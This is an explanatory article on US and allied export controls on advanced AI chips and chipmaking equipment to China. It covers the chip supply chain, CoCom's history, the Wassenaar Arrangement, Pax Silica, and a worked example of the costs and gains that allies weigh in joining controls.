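# Multilateral export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and why allies disagree over China

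## Chips, chipmaking tools and how an export control works

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before a listed item, service or technology can go to a particular destination, user or use. States have long applied such rules to weapons and nuclear materials. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the most advanced computer chips bound for China and to the machines that make those chips, arguing that both would strengthen the Chinese military. But American companies make only part of what a chip factory needs. Dutch, Japanese, German, South Korean and Taiwanese companies make much of the rest, including some products that have no competitors, and their governments decide under their own laws what those companies may sell. The United States has therefore pressed its allies to restrict sales to China too, and they have only partly done so.

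An export control is multilateral in the strict sense when all members of a standing regime agree on a list of items and each member applies the list under its own law. The most relevant regime here is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that keeps common lists of arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses. A plurilateral control is one that a few supplier states agree on outside the regimes, and a unilateral control is one that a single state imposes. The United States began the chip controls unilaterally, and the Netherlands and Japan later joined a reported plurilateral deal, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Most of the effort is not multilateral in the strict sense, although people still use that word for all of it.

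### One chip, from design to package

AI data centres are full of processors such as graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the core of AI computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. A GPU suits that work because it runs thousands of small multiply-and-add units side by side.

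Nvidia's engineers lay out the circuit with specialised software, which comes mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. Customers cannot easily switch to a rival's product. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that the design tools, the libraries of ready-made circuit parts, the engineers' skills and the factory's specifications must all work together before anyone can trust the result.

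Nvidia owns no chip factory. It sends the finished design to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. For the best chips, the foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan. A mask maker writes each layer of the circuit onto a plate called a mask or reticle. The foundry starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon, and a deposition tool lays a thin film over it. Another machine adds a light-sensitive coating called photoresist. A lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the coating, a chemical developer removes part of the coating according to the pattern, and an etching tool cuts away the film where the coating is gone. Other tools shoot ions into the silicon to change how it conducts, heat the wafer to repair the damage, clean it and measure the result. The cycle repeats for each of the dozens of layers in an advanced chip.

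A factory that lacks any one of these tools cannot finish the chip, so American controls cover much more than lithography. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that writes the rules, added 24 types of equipment. Its announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), lists etching, deposition, ion implantation, annealing (the heating step), inspection and cleaning tools as well.

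Lithography also limits the size of a chip, because the machine can expose only a limited area at a time. Nvidia's designs reached that limit, and with its Blackwell generation in 2024 the company began joining separate dies (single pieces of patterned silicon) into one processor. Smaller dies also mean fewer rejects, since each defect spoils less silicon. Electrical probes test the dies while they are still on the wafer, then a saw cuts them apart and the good ones go to packaging.

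Packaging joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that sits right beside it and has a very wide connection to it. Nvidia has used HBM in data-centre GPUs since 2016, while its desktop cards use cheaper, slower graphics memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs at 16-bit arithmetic has doubled about every 1.4 years, while their memory bandwidth has doubled only about every 3.3 or 3.4 years. Over five years, this compounds to roughly an elevenfold gain in speed but less than a threefold gain in bandwidth. So even with HBM, the processor spends more of its time waiting for data, and with ordinary memory it would wait far longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) gives this bottleneck as the reason for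 controlling HBM, and adds that China's domestic AI chips depend on imported stacks.

### What EUV and DUV machines do, and why they need servicing

The finer the lines a lithography machine can print, the more transistors fit on a chip and the less power each one uses. Fineness depends largely on the wavelength of the light. The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. EUV machines make this light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Because air and glass absorb EUV light, the machines have to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, has brought an EUV machine to market.

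An immersion DUV machine keeps a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image, but it still cannot print the finest patterns in a single exposure. A factory can get round this with multiple patterning, which splits a layer into two, three or four coarser patterns and prints them in turn. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way in 2018. (The "nanometres" in such names now label a generation of technology and don't measure anything on the chip.) Each extra exposure adds deposition and etching steps and another chance to misplace the pattern, so costs rise and the share of working chips falls. Withholding only EUV machines therefore makes advanced chips more expensive for China but not impossible, so the debate over export controls moves on to the older DUV machines.

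Both kinds of machine need regular support from their makers. A lithography machine has to place each layer on the last to within a few nanometres, on more than a hundred wafers an hour, and small amounts of heat, wear or dirt can throw it off. In etching tools, the plasma that cuts the wafer also slowly wears away the chamber around it. So the makers keep supplying spare parts, calibration, software updates and engineers, who also see where the machines are. In reply to a worry that Chinese factories might quietly resell whole production lines to military producers, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) notes that equipment exporters typically have staff on site to help run the machines.

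Servicing therefore gives a government some control over machines exported years ago. It is harder to say how fast output would fall without servicing, since the rate must differ from tool to tool, and a Chinese factory can train its own technicians and look for parts elsewhere.

### Who supplies what

A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that a buyer cut off from them has no adequate substitute. The market shares in the table come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of concentration along the AI supply chain. They are for 2025, except those for EUV and advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory), which date back to a 2021 source. The last column applies the definition of a chokepoint to Chinese buyers of the most advanced products.

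| Step | Main suppliers and their home states | Share of the market | Chokepoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | United States: Synopsys, Cadence; Germany: Siemens, through its EDA unit | 74% in three firms | Yes |
| Design of AI chips | United States: Nvidia, AMD; China: Huawei and others | About 86% in one firm | Partly |
| EUV lithography | Netherlands: ASML, with German mirrors (Zeiss) and lasers (Trumpf) | 100% in one firm | Yes |
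| Immersion DUV lithography | Netherlands: ASML; Japan: Nikon | Nearly all in two firms | Yes |
| Deposition, etching, cleaning, inspection | United States: Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA; Japan: Tokyo Electron | 70% of all chipmaking equipment in five firms, ASML among them | Yes, for the advanced tools |
| Wafers and photoresists | Japan: Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo; Germany, Taiwan and South Korea: further wafer makers | 90% of wafers in five firms | Partly |
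| Making advanced logic chips | Taiwan: TSMC; South Korea: Samsung; United States: Intel | 92% in Taiwan | Yes |
| HBM | South Korea: SK Hynix, Samsung; United States: Micron | Nearly all in three firms | Yes |
| Older chips and simpler tools | China: SMIC (chips), Naura (tools); many firms elsewhere | Spread widely | No |

The 92 per cent figure for Taiwan is probably too high by now, since TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona. Nvidia's 86 per cent share of sales does not by itself make it a chokepoint, because Chinese companies already design AI chips but have trouble getting anyone to make them in quantity. HBM looks more like a chokepoint. Economists measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the squares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and three equal firms score 3,333. *Artificial Intelligence* puts HBM at 4,174, which fits a market of three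 firms with one well ahead.

Experts disagree about how far China lags. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites one assessment that puts Chinese manufacturing "generations behind" in segments such as EUV, and another that finds Chinese chips close to parity with recent Western designs. Both can be right, because a country can design a good chip without being able to manufacture it by the million at a tolerable cost.

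No country in the table covers every step. The United States leads in design and in several kinds of tool, but it has no maker of advanced lithography machines and only one of the three HBM suppliers. CSIS quotes an Accenture estimate that the inputs to a typical chip may cross a border 70 times or more before the product reaches its buyer.

### The four kinds of control

American rules reach a transaction in four ways, and what sets each one off is different.

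The first trigger is the item itself. A government publishes a list with technical thresholds, and any item that meets them needs a licence for export to the named destinations. The US list is the Commerce Control List. Since December 2024 it has included HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, a threshold that every stack then in production exceeded. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose bandwidth per area rather than total bandwidth so that chip designers could not avoid the rule by using more, smaller stacks. The entry covers HBM shipped separately. Once the memory is in a package with a processor, the processor thresholds determine whether the package needs a licence.

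Export controls can also apply to specific users. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, including the Chinese technology company Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and the toolmaker Naura. Selling ordinary chipmaking parts to Naura can require a licence even when selling them to an unlisted firm would not. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides which organisations to list. It adds a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

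End-use controls cover unlisted goods when the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that they are for a restricted use. From October 2022, the United States required a licence for any item under its jurisdiction going to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips. According to CSIS, "advanced" meant logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below, or flash storage with 128 layers or more. The bureau has revised the definition twice since. A plain vacuum pump for such a factory needs a licence, but it may not need one if it is going to a factory that makes chips for washing machines.

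Controls on services apply to what a person does. An American engineer needs a licence to repair a wholly foreign machine in an advanced Chinese chip factory, even though the machine is outside US jurisdiction. Washington had previously reserved this power for work that helped others build weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 the bureau reasoned that advanced chips could contribute to such weapons, so it applied the same provision to support for making the chips. CSIS calls that judgement novel, and it does stretch the original idea considerably.

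The four overlap, and an exporter has to satisfy all that apply. For example, a replacement part for a machine already in China may qualify for an exception under the item list but still need a licence because it is going into a supercomputer. The United States also uses the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to extend its controls to many foreign-made goods produced with American technology.

### What a licence requirement leaves open

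Unlike a ban, a licence requirement leaves officials room to approve an export. The exporter must apply for a licence, and officials decide according to the review policy attached to the requirement. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless something is wrong with the application. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the details of each application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant shows a special reason.

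US export policy for the same machine can depend on who owns the Chinese factory that will use it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set a presumption of denial for most applications. It made an exception for equipment going to factories in China owned by companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country. Those applications would be reviewed case by case, considering the level of technology, the customers and the compliance plans. A South Korean memory maker with a plant in China therefore had a better chance of getting a tool than its Chinese competitor did. For HBM, the 2024 rule went further and set a presumption of approval for foreign-owned companies of this kind.

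The 2022 chip rule limited sales almost as much as a ban would have, and press reports often call it one, as CSIS does at one point. But unlike with a ban, officials can loosen the policy for reviewing license applications without changing the list of controlled items, as Washington has since done for some AI chips.

### The main American rules and their declared purpose

The Bureau of Industry and Security has built the present system in three large steps. In the second, it issued two rules on the same day, the equipment rule already mentioned and a chip rule, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia had responded to the first thresholds with slightly slower chips for the Chinese market. In the bureau's view, these trained AI models nearly as well.

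| Date | What the rule did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for advanced AI chips and certain chipmaking equipment going to China, and added end-use and service controls |
| October 2023, equipment | Listed more types of equipment and extended the licence requirement to other countries under a US arms embargo |
| October 2023, chips | Reset the thresholds to cover Nvidia's slower chips, and widened the range of destinations |
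| December 2024 | Added controls on 24 types of equipment, three types of software and HBM, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List |

The declared purpose of all these controls is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in 2022 that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and to run AI surveillance without regard for human rights. It also argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, makes it hard for sellers to tell harmless customers from dangerous ones. If that is right, controls aimed only at known military buyers will miss many dangerous customers, and restricting sales to the whole country starts to look reasonable.

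By December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security was saying that its controls were mainly meant to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare and to impair its development of "an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem". The second aim was not entirely new, because the 2022 rule had already treated Chinese production of advanced chips as a danger. But the new wording is broader, since an entire domestic industry serves carmakers and phone companies as well as the army. A year earlier Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, had said more bluntly that America was a couple of years ahead of China in AI and chip design, and "No way are we going to let them catch up." A government that accepts the military case for controls can still object to the goal of keeping China behind, particularly if its own companies sell the machines.

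## Informal coordination among states, from CoCom to Pax Silica

No treaty obliges any state to keep advanced chips or chipmaking machines from China. Even multilateral controls rest only on promises among a regime's members to control the same items. Each government grants or refuses licences itself, and no international court or inspector oversees its decisions.

All members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have agreed to list the EUV lithography machines that ASML makes in the Netherlands, so that control is multilateral, but Dutch officials decide whether a particular machine may go to Shanghai. If only the Dutch, Japanese and American governments agreed to control an older machine, that control would be plurilateral. If Washington alone controlled it, the control would be unilateral, and a Chinese factory could try to buy the machine from a Dutch or Japanese maker. In each case the exporter's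 own government enforces the control, unless the United States invokes its foreign direct product rule.

### How CoCom worked

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). American, British and French officials planned it in confidential talks in 1949, the year of the first Soviet nuclear test. Most NATO members and Japan joined. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989, bringing the total to seventeen members. A related body called ChinCom handled exports to China.

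Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2025), the fullest recent account of CoCom's record, describes the arrangement as a "gentlemen's agreement". It never became a treaty because several governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. Delegates met regularly in Paris and negotiated three lists, one each for nuclear goods, munitions, and industrial goods with both civilian and military uses, such as supercomputers and semiconductors. Every decision needed the consent of all members.

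Each government then applied the lists under its own law. When a company wanted to sell a listed item to a Soviet buyer, its government could ask the other members for an exception. The government had to show that the item no longer mattered militarily or that the buyer was unlikely to use it for military purposes. Any other member could block the request. This veto was the strongest part of the system because it gave governments a say in each other's individual sales.

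CoCom had little power to enforce its rules. In the 1980s it had a staff of fourteen, and it could neither inspect factories nor fine companies. Outside CoCom, the United States used the Battle Act of 1951 to threaten to cut aid to allies that traded with communist countries, but this threat lost its force as Europe and Japan grew rich.

The exceptions gradually weakened the system. During the détente of the 1970s, members, including the United States, asked for thousands of them a year. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped them improve the guidance of their ballistic missiles. Other members also suspected Washington of delaying their companies' deals while approving similar American ones, which gave them less reason to turn down business themselves.

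### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In 1987 American intelligence analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had propellers more sophisticated than any the Soviet Union had made before. The new propellers were quieter, which made the submarines harder for NATO to track. American investigators traced the propellers to eight computer-controlled milling machines. The Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state-owned company Kongsberg Våpenfabrik had supplied the machines to a Leningrad shipyard between 1982 and 1984, although CoCom's rules forbade the sale.

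Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it changed its mind after learning that French companies were already selling the Soviets similar equipment, also in breach of the rules. The French government defended these sales, saying that the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits, that détente had been in fashion, and that CoCom didn't work very well anyway. While investigating Kongsberg, the Norwegian police also found that the French toolmaker Forest-Liné had sold the Soviets tens of millions of dollars' worth of advanced milling machines, which could make aircraft fuselages and turbine blades for jet engines. The authorities arrested four of Forest-Liné's top executives.

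CoCom could not punish anyone, so national governments had to. The Japanese government and the US House of Representatives moved to impose sanctions on Toshiba, including a ban on its products in American military stores, but by then the Soviet navy already had its propellers.

The claim that the milling machines made the submarines so much quieter comes from Washington, which had reason to make the effect sound large. More important for coordination, Toshiba obeyed the rules until it saw competitors from another member country break them without penalty. Members of such an agreement therefore need to be able to see what the others are selling, because each has an incentive to break the rules if it thinks the others already have.

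### What CoCom's record suggests about controls on China

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons. Control lists tend to grow, which weakens enforcement and tempts members to defect. The target obtains much of the technology anyway. Trying to prevent this causes conflict among allies, even when they agree about the danger.

Their explanation for the growth starts with a practical difficulty. CoCom's members wanted to block military goods without restricting ordinary trade, but a computer that runs a payroll can also help design a missile. The Bucy Report, written for the US Defense Department in 1976, recommended that officials focus on the know-how for designing and making products. It argued that even commercial computers should be controlled, because using them would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. The department then drew up a list covering fifteen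 broad fields.

When Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan in 1979, some rode in trucks built at the Kama River plant, which Western companies had helped to equip. Members of Congress were outraged, and the US government pressed its allies to restrict personal computers, including models sold in ordinary shops. Allied governments complained that the Americans were presenting foreign policy aims as security concerns.

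The Biden administration promised to avoid this. Its National Security Advisor, Jake Sullivan, spoke of a "small yard" of critical technologies behind a "high fence". The controls have still expanded, through the American rules of 2023 and 2024 and smaller steps. For example, after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Washington put six Chinese aerospace companies on the Entity List. One former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that he had fought every day to keep the yard small.

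Controls can also be loosened. By the same account, CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow list, and they agreed to drop many industrial items after the Berlin Wall fell. The lists seem to have grown and shrunk with the level of fear in Washington. In 2025, the Trump administration similarly restricted American chip-design software and Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, then allowed both again by August, reportedly in return for Chinese concessions on critical minerals. Such trades create a problem for allies that have copied the American rules.

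In 1963 the KGB set up a directorate to acquire Western technology. By the early 1980s about a thousand of its officers worldwide were doing this work, including about sixty at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley and a hundred at the embassy in Tokyo. They bribed customs officials, placed agents in companies and set up dummy firms. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director estimated that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands.

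The quarrels among allies were worst after Poland declared martial law in 1981. Washington imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union and applied them to European companies that were supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments feared the Soviet army and belonged to an alliance against it, but they still told the companies to ignore the American order and honour their contracts.

### Whether CoCom slowed the Soviet military

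A control can leak and still delay the target, so all this smuggling doesn't prove that CoCom failed. Delay may be all that governments can reasonably hope for from a control. The economist Philip Hanson, whose 1981 study of Soviet trade and technology Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Lind and Mastanduno accept that the embargo plausibly helped. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years.

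The Defense Department later used documents from a Soviet defector to calculate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from between 10 and 12 years in the mid-1970s to between 4 and 6 years in the mid-1980s. That would make the mid-1970s lead at least twice as long as Mountain thought in 1978, though perhaps the two estimates measured different things. Both also came from people with a stake in the answer, since Mountain was judging his own programme and the later estimate supported a case for tighter controls. The lead could also have had many causes, so neither figure shows how long it would have been without CoCom.

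Lind and Mastanduno think the main cause was the Soviet economy. Factory managers risked missing their quotas if they tried a new process. Engineers spent years copying a Western production line, and by the time they finished, Western companies had moved on. In the chemical industry, some plant managers made British suppliers rewrite the instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three turns anticlockwise. The chemical plants are good evidence for this view because the Soviets had bought the equipment from its makers, who also helped them, and still could not manage without them.

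Microelectronics is a harder case, because the Soviets had to steal or smuggle much of the technology they used. Stolen equipment came without reliable documentation or any contact with the manufacturer, and using a thousand KGB officers to acquire it was expensive. CoCom probably made the Soviet Union, already a weak innovator, somewhat weaker, but nobody has managed to measure by how much.

On either reading, China is a more difficult target than the Soviet Union was. Its companies compete in world markets and have repeatedly absorbed foreign technology and improved on it. Lind and Mastanduno give the examples of solar cells, where China now supplies about 80 per cent of world exports, and lithium-ion batteries, where it supplies about 80 per cent of the world market. If Soviet technology lagged mainly because of Soviet incompetence rather than CoCom's controls, the United States and its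 allies cannot count on China falling behind in the same way.

### Why coordination is harder now

The United States and its close partners still control the most advanced technology, so in that respect conditions are at least as favourable as they were in 1949. Lind and Mastanduno find three other conditions worse.

CoCom's members had joined military alliances against the Soviet Union, and crises over Berlin and Cuba repeatedly reminded them of the threat it posed. Governments agree much less about China, which the Netherlands and Germany see as a distant country that poses no direct military threat.

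Trade has changed even more. CoCom's members did at most 10 per cent of their trade with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It also supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium and other critical minerals, and has already cut off exports of them in retaliation for American controls.

The last difference is that a CoCom decision applied to all members at once, while American officials now negotiate with one government at a time, as they did before the Dutch and Japanese restrictions of 2023. Chinese companies used the months between the American announcement and the allied rules to stockpile DUV machines, chemicals and other supplies. In this respect a loose arrangement is worse than CoCom was, whatever one thinks of CoCom's results, because buyers who have advance notice can stock up on the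 items the allies are about to restrict.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement and its Russian member

When the Cold War ended, CoCom's members disbanded it and invited their former opponents to join a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996. Like CoCom, it is not a treaty, but its members commit to much less than CoCom's did.

| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1949 to 1994 | Since 1996 |
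| Members | 17 at the end, all American allies | 42, including Russia, India and South Africa |
| Target | The Soviet Union and its allies; China through ChinCom | None named |
| Adding an item to the list | All members must agree | All members must agree |
| Selling a listed item | Other members can veto an exception | The exporter's government decides alone |

The last row matters most in practice. A Wassenaar member that lists EUV machines has no duty to block their export to China or anywhere else. Members mainly exchange information and try to keep their lists alike. This arrangement suited the 1990s, when most members worried about states such as Iran and North Korea and none wanted to name a great power as the target.

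The list also changes slowly, since adding an item can take up to three years. At the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, Nvidia's data-centre processors become more than four times as fast in that time, so a threshold officials chose at the start of the talks could be badly out of date by the end.

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the delay has sometimes become a deadlock. In 2022 and 2023, members proposed new entries for quantum computers, advanced chipmaking equipment and AI chips, but Russia objected, and the members agreed only on minor and editorial changes. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Russia has also kept selling sensitive goods to unstable places and has used Wassenaar's information exchange to gather intelligence. China does not belong to the arrangement. Some commentators want to turn it into a treaty aimed at China and Russia, but it is hard to see how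 the members could agree to that by consensus while Russia is one of them.

Several governments have instead bypassed the Russian veto by adopting national controls similar to the blocked proposals. Spain did so for quantum computers, the Netherlands for chipmaking equipment and the United States for AI chips. Britain and Canada introduced matching rules in 2024, and other advanced economies followed in late 2024 and 2025. People in the field call this "Wassenaar minus one", because the participants act as though everyone except Russia had agreed.

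These controls are plurilateral as defined here, even though their text comes from a multilateral forum. Using that text helps governments because engineers and lawyers from many countries have already worked on the wording, and a government can present the controls as part of an established regime without mentioning China or American pressure. But each government adopts the rules when it likes and can change them later without asking the others. As under Wassenaar, each also applies them at its own discretion, so two countries with the same entry on their lists may treat the same Chinese customer differently.

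### Proposals for a successor to CoCom

Kevin Wolf, a former US Commerce Department official, and the analyst Emily Weinstein have proposed "CoCom's daughter", a new regime closer to the original CoCom. Its members would be democracies that produce advanced technology, and its controls would target Russia, China and other authoritarian states. Wolf and Weinstein see an opening because such democracies imposed controls on Russia together, and unusually quickly, after it invaded Ukraine. The regime would also coordinate controls for purposes that CoCom did not have, such as punishing human rights abuses and making supply chains more secure.

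Lind and Mastanduno advise against it. Most of the candidates depend on both the United States and China, and joining would look like choosing between them. Even in 1949, when the Soviet threat was greater and trade with the Soviet Union mattered far less, many governments hesitated, which is why CoCom was so informal and secretive. South Korea might decline the invitation, and Washington would then have to tolerate a large gap in the regime or pressure a treaty ally. Lind and Mastanduno also expect the wider aims to make agreement harder, because each added aim gives some member a new reason to object.

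The trade objection is strong. The Russian precedent helps only a little, since Russia had started a war in Europe and China is a much more important market for the countries that make chips and tools. But Lind and Mastanduno are less convincing on what should replace the proposal. They blame the lack of a regime for the lag that let Chinese companies stockpile, and they concede that a regime could align national rules and improve enforcement. They advise keeping the controls narrow and not coercing allies. This would hold the coalition together longer, but would not by itself get several governments to announce a rule on the same day. CoCom managed that without a treaty, and a small group of supplier states could in principle copy its procedure, with a short list of controlled items and no declared target, and leave human rights and supply chains to other bodies.

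### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the Trump administration's State Department launched a different kind of coalition, Pax Silica, to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The founding signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. By August 2026 Pax Silica had 25 signatories. A separate statement on wider access to AI had 35, including at least 10 countries that had not signed Pax Silica.

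Many of the newcomers joined at a summit in June 2026. Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China* lists the European Union and three of its members (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama) and Kazakhstan. Few of these make anything that a Chinese chip factory could not get elsewhere. Pax Silica is concerned with minerals, ports and energy as much as with lithography, which explains why it includes members that would make little sense in an export control regime.

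The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, does not mention exports. Its signatories support joint work on investment security, infrastructure and incentives, and want to reduce "excessive dependencies". The closest provision to export controls says it is important to work together in enforcing "our respective policies" on sensitive technologies. The word "respective" lets each government keep the policy it already had. The declaration contains no list of controlled items, no duty to refuse a licence and no way to object to another member's sale.

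Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* reports that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs the initiative, gave journalists few details of what members would have to do, though he mentioned sharing information. He did not directly answer an Australian journalist who asked whether members would have to curb exports to China. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, calls the initiative a non-binding declaration of intent that brings no new semiconductor policy.

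The Netherlands joined Pax Silica partly to strengthen its case against a tighter export control, which makes its accession a good test of whether membership constrains a government. Foreign trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma signed in Washington in June 2026, on a trip made mainly to argue against the MATCH Act, a bill that would let the United States stop ASML from selling and servicing its less advanced machines in China. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, explains that the Dutch cabinet hoped to look like a reliable partner and so persuade Congress that existing Dutch restrictions were enough. The government had waited to sign until other Europeans would too, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) confirms that the Commission signed on behalf of the EU.

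Washington has asked its partners to coordinate their export controls and investment screening while allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 AI chip to China in return for a 25 per cent fee, which has not made it easier to ask them for more. Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security, quoted by the think tank CEPA, describes the arrangement as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." Exceptions under CoCom drew the same complaint, though a CoCom member could have vetoed the sale.

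In November 2026 ten members (the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain) signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose full text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). It defines the technologies they want to protect as goods, software, materials and knowledge, and the means of producing them, that would give a hostile actor a meaningful military advantage or "undue economic leverage". Chipmaking machines clearly fit this definition, but many other things could too. The signatories agreed to set up working groups, with five proposed, including one on supply chains and one on security, but they did not agree to restrict any export. They also did not settle on a name for AI. The American government now calls it "super intelligence", according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for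 safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026), and a footnote to the declaration explains that for some participants the phrase means artificial intelligence.

The working groups could still become a firmer arrangement. Mint, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the signatories plan a joint list of critical technologies, and negotiating such a list was CoCom's main task. But the declaration does not mention one, and a list would restrict exports only if each government wrote it into its licensing law. The reference to economic leverage also goes beyond the military purpose that CoCom's members agreed on most easily.

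None of the ten signatories of the Pax Silica declaration makes EUV machines. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were likely to sign within days, according to Mint and Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”*, an Italian report. Key4biz adds that the Commission had reservations about the declaration's vague definitions and its effect on the EU's freedom to make its own rules.

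## When joint controls benefit each participating state

Without a treaty, each government will join in controls on sales to China only while it prefers the result to selling. Supporters of joint controls argue that every participant gains. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, a 2026 article calling for a new plurilateral regime on chipmaking equipment, points out that American, Japanese and Dutch companies would all face the same restrictions. In addition, chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would no longer compete with Chinese ones for ASML's DUV machines. Whether these gains outweigh the lost sales depends on four conditions.

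Joint controls benefit each participant only if the controlled item matters to security. If the Chinese army and Chinese AI developers could manage equally well without it, the participants would lose sales and gain nothing. Allied governments accept the security argument for some chipmaking tools but doubt it for others. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a November 2024 CSIS report by Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, says they find the argument more persuasive for machines that make 7-nanometre processors than for those that make 128-layer flash storage. Talks on a full agreement between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reportedly broke down over equipment for making memory chips and older processors.

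China must also be unable to buy comparable items from suppliers outside the control. Where foreign availability, the ability to buy from such suppliers, is high, the participants lose sales while China loses very little. Foreign availability varies greatly by tool. One American and one Israeli company dominate the market for tools that inspect packaging done on whole wafers, so Chinese factories could turn to the Israeli company if only Washington restricted these tools. Suppliers outside a control notice such openings. When Japan and the Netherlands announced stricter rules, The Asia Business Daily's *After the US, Japan and the Netherlands Set Advanced Technology Export Barriers* reported on an analysis by a South Korean trade-security institute, which suggested that the rules would affect South Korea little and might even create opportunities for it.

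Each government also has to value denying China the item more than it values the sales. Otherwise it will refuse to join, or will join and then grant licences generously, unless another state compensates or threatens it.

Finally, each government must be able to see whether the others comply, because suspicions of cheating can weaken a joint control, as they did under CoCom. Modern chip tools are harder to monitor than the milling machines Toshiba sold. Factories use the same etching tools for many generations of chip, so a Chinese customer can lie to the seller about what it will make with them. Government decisions can also be hard to see. For example, the Dutch government might never publish a change from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial.

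### An illustration with three suppliers

The numbers in this example are invented to show how these conditions work together. Suppose a leader and two allies are the only suppliers of a machine, and each earns 10 by selling it to China. If all three withhold it, the leader gains 30 in security and each ally gains 6. If any of them sells, China gets the machine and none of the three gains security.

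An ally that withholds exports loses 10 and gains 6, so it needs a payment of at least 4 to join. The leader loses 10 and gains 30, for a net gain of 20, so it can pay each of the two allies 4 and still be 12 better off.

Now suppose that Chinese buyers would give a lone remaining seller much of the business the others had turned away, so that it would earn 20. Sales that replace those another country has forbidden are called backfill. Each ally would now get 6 by staying in the coalition and 20 by leaving, so it needs a payment of 14 to stay. The two allies together need 28, but the leader gains only 20 from the coalition, so payments alone cannot hold it together.

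| What happens | Leader | First ally | Second ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three sell | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All withhold, no payments | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| All withhold, leader pays each ally 4 | 22 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second ally sells, no backfill | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Only the second ally sells and backfills | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All withhold, leader pays each ally 14 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

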